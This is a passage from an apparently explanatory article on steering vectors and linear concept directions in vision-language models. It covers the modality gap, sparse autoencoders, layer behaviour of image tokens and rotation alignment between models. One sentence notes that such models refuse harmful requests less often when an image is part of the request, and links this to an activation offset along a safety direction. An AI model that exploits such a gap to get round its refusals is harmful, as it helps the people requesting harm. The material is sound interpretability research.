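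These percentages compare vectors over each one's usable range of strengths, not at equal strength, and transferred vectors needed larger strengths. The percentages may also be too high. A tie counted as a failure, but when the judge guessed instead of declaring one, it was right half the time, so a useless vector could score well above zero.

The clearest failure was left versus right, possibly because of the method. Zeng and colleagues averaged over all image tokens, which removes most of the information about position, since an object's position depends on which tokens contain it. For example, if a picture has two tokens, (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for grass, the average is (0.5, 0.5) whichever side the dog is on. Zeng and colleagues also added the same vector to every token, which can't directly move an object from one side to the other. The spatial vector in the CV-Bench experiment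 didn't have to distinguish left from right.

### How the modality gap affects reading and steering

Even when a direction transfers, images and text may occupy different regions of activation space. In the simplest case, an image activation equals the activation for a matching text plus a constant offset g. Contrasts between images are then the same as contrasts between texts:

(h⁺ + g) − (h⁻ + g) = h⁺ − h⁻

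But every reading score changes by the same amount:

vᵀ(h + g) = vᵀh + vᵀg

Take the direction v = (0.8, 0.6) from the politeness example, where a threshold of 3.9 separated the two groups, and suppose that images add g = (3, 1). Then vᵀg = 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3, and the scores are:

| Input | Without the concept | With the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.8, 1.2, 2.2 | 6.0, 6.4, 6.8 |
| Images | 3.8, 4.2, 5.2 | 9.0, 9.4, 9.8 |

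The direction separates the images as well as it separates the texts, but two of the three images without the concept now score above the threshold. Raising the threshold for images to 6.9 fixes this. Only the part of the offset along v changes the scores. An offset of (−3, 4) is longer, but it would not change any score because it is perpendicular to v.

One can correct for the offset without labels by subtracting the average image activation from each image's activation and the average text activation from each text's. This works only if the concept is equally common in both sets. If 90% of the images contain the concept but only 10% of the texts do, the difference between the averages includes much of the concept, so subtracting the averages removes that part of the concept along with the offset.

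Vision-language models refuse harmful requests less often when part of the request is an image. One reason could be an offset in their activations along the direction that represents safety.

Steering is less directly affected, because adding αv moves an activation by the same amount wherever it starts. But the effect on later layers may depend on the starting point. The MLP in the example with "Sorry" and "Sure" adds 2 × max(0, x − 0.5), where x is the first entry of the activation. Raising x from 0 to 1 increases its output by 1. If images lower x by 1, the same steering vector moves x from −1 to 0 and the output doesn't change. If images raise x by 1, the vector moves x from 1 to 2 and the output increases by 2. A steering strength chosen on text may therefore be too weak or too strong for image tokens.

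*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions that images and text share despite the gap between them. It studied four models, including CLIP and SigLIP, that represent a whole image or caption as a single vector, called an embedding. In CLIP and SigLIP, two images or two captions had more similar embeddings than an image and a caption did.

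The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings from each model. Almost all the weight went to dictionary vectors that the autoencoder used only for images or only for captions. When the researchers used each dictionary vector to tell images from captions, many did little better than guessing, so these vectors were nearly perpendicular to the gap. The split in how the autoencoder used the vectors therefore may not rule out shared directions.

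Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the fact that a sparse autoencoder keeps only the highest scores. Suppose that a dictionary vector for dogs counts as active above a score of 5, and that dog captions score 4.8, dog pictures score 5.2, and everything else scores between 0 and 4. The vector is then active only for images, even though it picks out dogs in both and its scores barely distinguish images from captions overall. If many scores lie near the threshold, a small offset along a direction can therefore determine whether a vector counts as active.

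These embeddings aren't the activations of a language model that processes image tokens, and the gap is only approximately a constant offset. If it depends on what the picture shows, contrasts between images will also differ from contrasts between texts. This may partly explain the low similarities between text and image vectors in the emotion study, since a constant offset would have cancelled out.

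### Image tokens change less from layer to layer

The layer a text vector comes from may also matter. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026) compared image and text tokens at every layer of six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It measured how evenly the activations spread over different directions, how many dimensions they vary in locally, and how sharply each token's path through activation space turns from one layer to the next. All three measures settled in the early layers for image tokens but kept changing throughout the network for text tokens.

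The first two measures can't show whether a concept's direction persists, because they stay the same if a layer rotates all the activations together. The third can't either, because it stays constant if the path keeps turning at the same rate. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also replaced the image tokens at one layer with those from an earlier layer, leaving the text tokens unchanged. The captions kept almost the same meaning, even when the layers were far apart. When the researchers replaced the text tokens instead, the captions changed more as the distance between the layers grew.

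The model still uses the image tokens after the early layers. Removing all of them after an early layer changed the captions a great deal, and the captions came close to the originals only if the tokens remained until the later layers. For questions with one-word answers, the model could do without them sooner.

Later layers thus seem able to use image tokens from different layers largely interchangeably, while text vectors from distant layers can be nearly perpendicular. A text vector from one layer may therefore work on image tokens while a vector for the same concept from another layer fails, even if both detect the concept well in text. In the image generation experiments, text vectors worked best on images at the middle layers in all three models.

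### Models that agree up to a rotation

A vision-language model built on a text-only model keeps that model's coordinates, so one can add a vector from the text-only model directly to its activations. Two separately trained models don't share coordinates, but their concept directions might still be arranged the same way relative to one another. Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* for directions defined by their effect on the output.

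Here the Jacobian J gives the change in the final activations that results from a small change at an earlier layer, summed over the current and later tokens and averaged over many texts. If uₜ is the row of the output matrix for word t, adjusted for the last normalisation, then

vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

is the direction in which a small change raises that word's logit fastest, on average. The vectors vₜ for all words make up the model's Jacobian space, or J-space. For example, suppose that J turns a change of (a, b) into a change of (2b, a) in the final activation, and that the output row for "dog" is (1, 0). Then v for "dog" is (0, 2), and adding (0, 1) raises the logit of "dog" by 2.

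Suppose one model has the vectors (1, 0) for "dog" and (0.8, 0.6) for "wolf", while another has (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The angle between the two words is the same in both models, and rotating the first model's vectors by 90 degrees gives the second model's. But adding the first model's "dog" vector to the second model unrotated leaves the logit of "dog" unchanged and lowers that of "wolf" by 0.6. Adding the rotated vector raises the two logits by 1 and 0.8, the same amounts as adding the original vector to the first model.

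Even if we know that a rotation exists, we still have to estimate it, using items that both models represent, such as words or pictures. A single angle specifies a rotation in two dimensions, but a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers. The two models' activations may also have different numbers of dimensions, in which case the map has to drop some, and we can't add the original vector to the other model's activations.

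Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 1,446 words to carry vectors from a language model into the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL. They then took words left out of the fit, such as "elephant" and "dog", rotated the difference between their vectors and added it to the image patches of a photograph of a dog. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL named the new object:

| Source of the vector | Success |
|---|---|
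| Qwen3-VL's own J-space | 99% |
| Language models, after a rotation | 87% |
| Language models, after a general linear map | 84% |
| GloVe word vectors, after a rotation | 51% |

The second row averages over four language models, one of which was also trained on images. The other three alone reached 91%. GloVe vectors come only from counts of which words occur together, so much of the shared structure may reflect those counts.

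When the researchers used the vector to change only one half of a picture of two dogs side by side, the model named the new object for that half alone in 92% of cases. A rotation fitted on mismatched words never achieved this. The vector therefore did more than make the model output "elephant" regardless of the picture, although it also produced the new name on 26% of plain grey images.

Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, which could have produced the agreement, so Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers trained only on pictures and category numbers. Vectors from language models still raised the score of the intended category, but only 23% as much as a classifier's own vectors did. For transfer from classifiers to language models, the figure was 20%. About two thirds of the rise also appeared in closely related categories. Image models trained without labels, and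 then given a simple classifier, showed no convincing agreement in J-space. Vision and language models therefore share only part of their geometry when they are not trained on paired images and text.

Xing and colleagues also needed a map in the emotion study. Vectors for the same emotion in Ministral 3 and Qwen3-VL had similarities near zero. They then fitted a map between the two models' activations on general photographs, without using the emotion vectors or their labels. This raised the average similarity to 0.47, and the mapped vectors could steer the other model.

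Normalisation partly explains why a rotation is enough, even though the log-odds argument allowed any invertible change of coordinates. Suppose we double the first entry of every activation before a layer rescales it to length 1. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) come out unchanged, so a linear map that undoes the doubling after rescaling would have to leave every activation unchanged. But (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.8) and then (0.83, 0.55), so no linear map can undo the doubling. A rotation can still be undone after rescaling, because it preserves lengths. Normalisation therefore gives the angles within one model a definite meaning, but it doesn't explain why two models have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models learn the same relations between concepts because their data describe the same world.

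### Which explanations apply to images

Some explanations apply unchanged to multimodal models because they concern only the arithmetic of activations and logits. They cover why subtraction and averaging isolate a concept, why attention doesn't dilute a shift added at every token, and how words compete in the softmax.

Other explanations apply only if images and text share directions, including the explanations of why a vector found in text can detect concepts in pictures or steer image tokens. The derivations of why training produces directions don't determine how image tokens represent a concept. The derivation for truth relied on patterns in text, so it doesn't show whether a model encodes a mismatch between a caption and a picture in the same direction as truth in text.

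Models trained on text and images from the start are harder to predict, since they have no earlier text directions to inherit. They could learn one direction for both text and images, or separate directions that later layers combine. Zeng and colleagues' transfer result shows that shared weights can support common directions, but a model with shared weights may still have started from a trained language model. Comparing text and image vectors at several points while a model trains from scratch would be more informative.

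The theory of the output layer also needs an extension for models that generate images. In text, the log-odds between two alternative next words, such as "king" and "queen", can define a concept. But a happy face and a sad one differ in many image tokens, so there may be no single pair of tokens whose log-odds define the concept.
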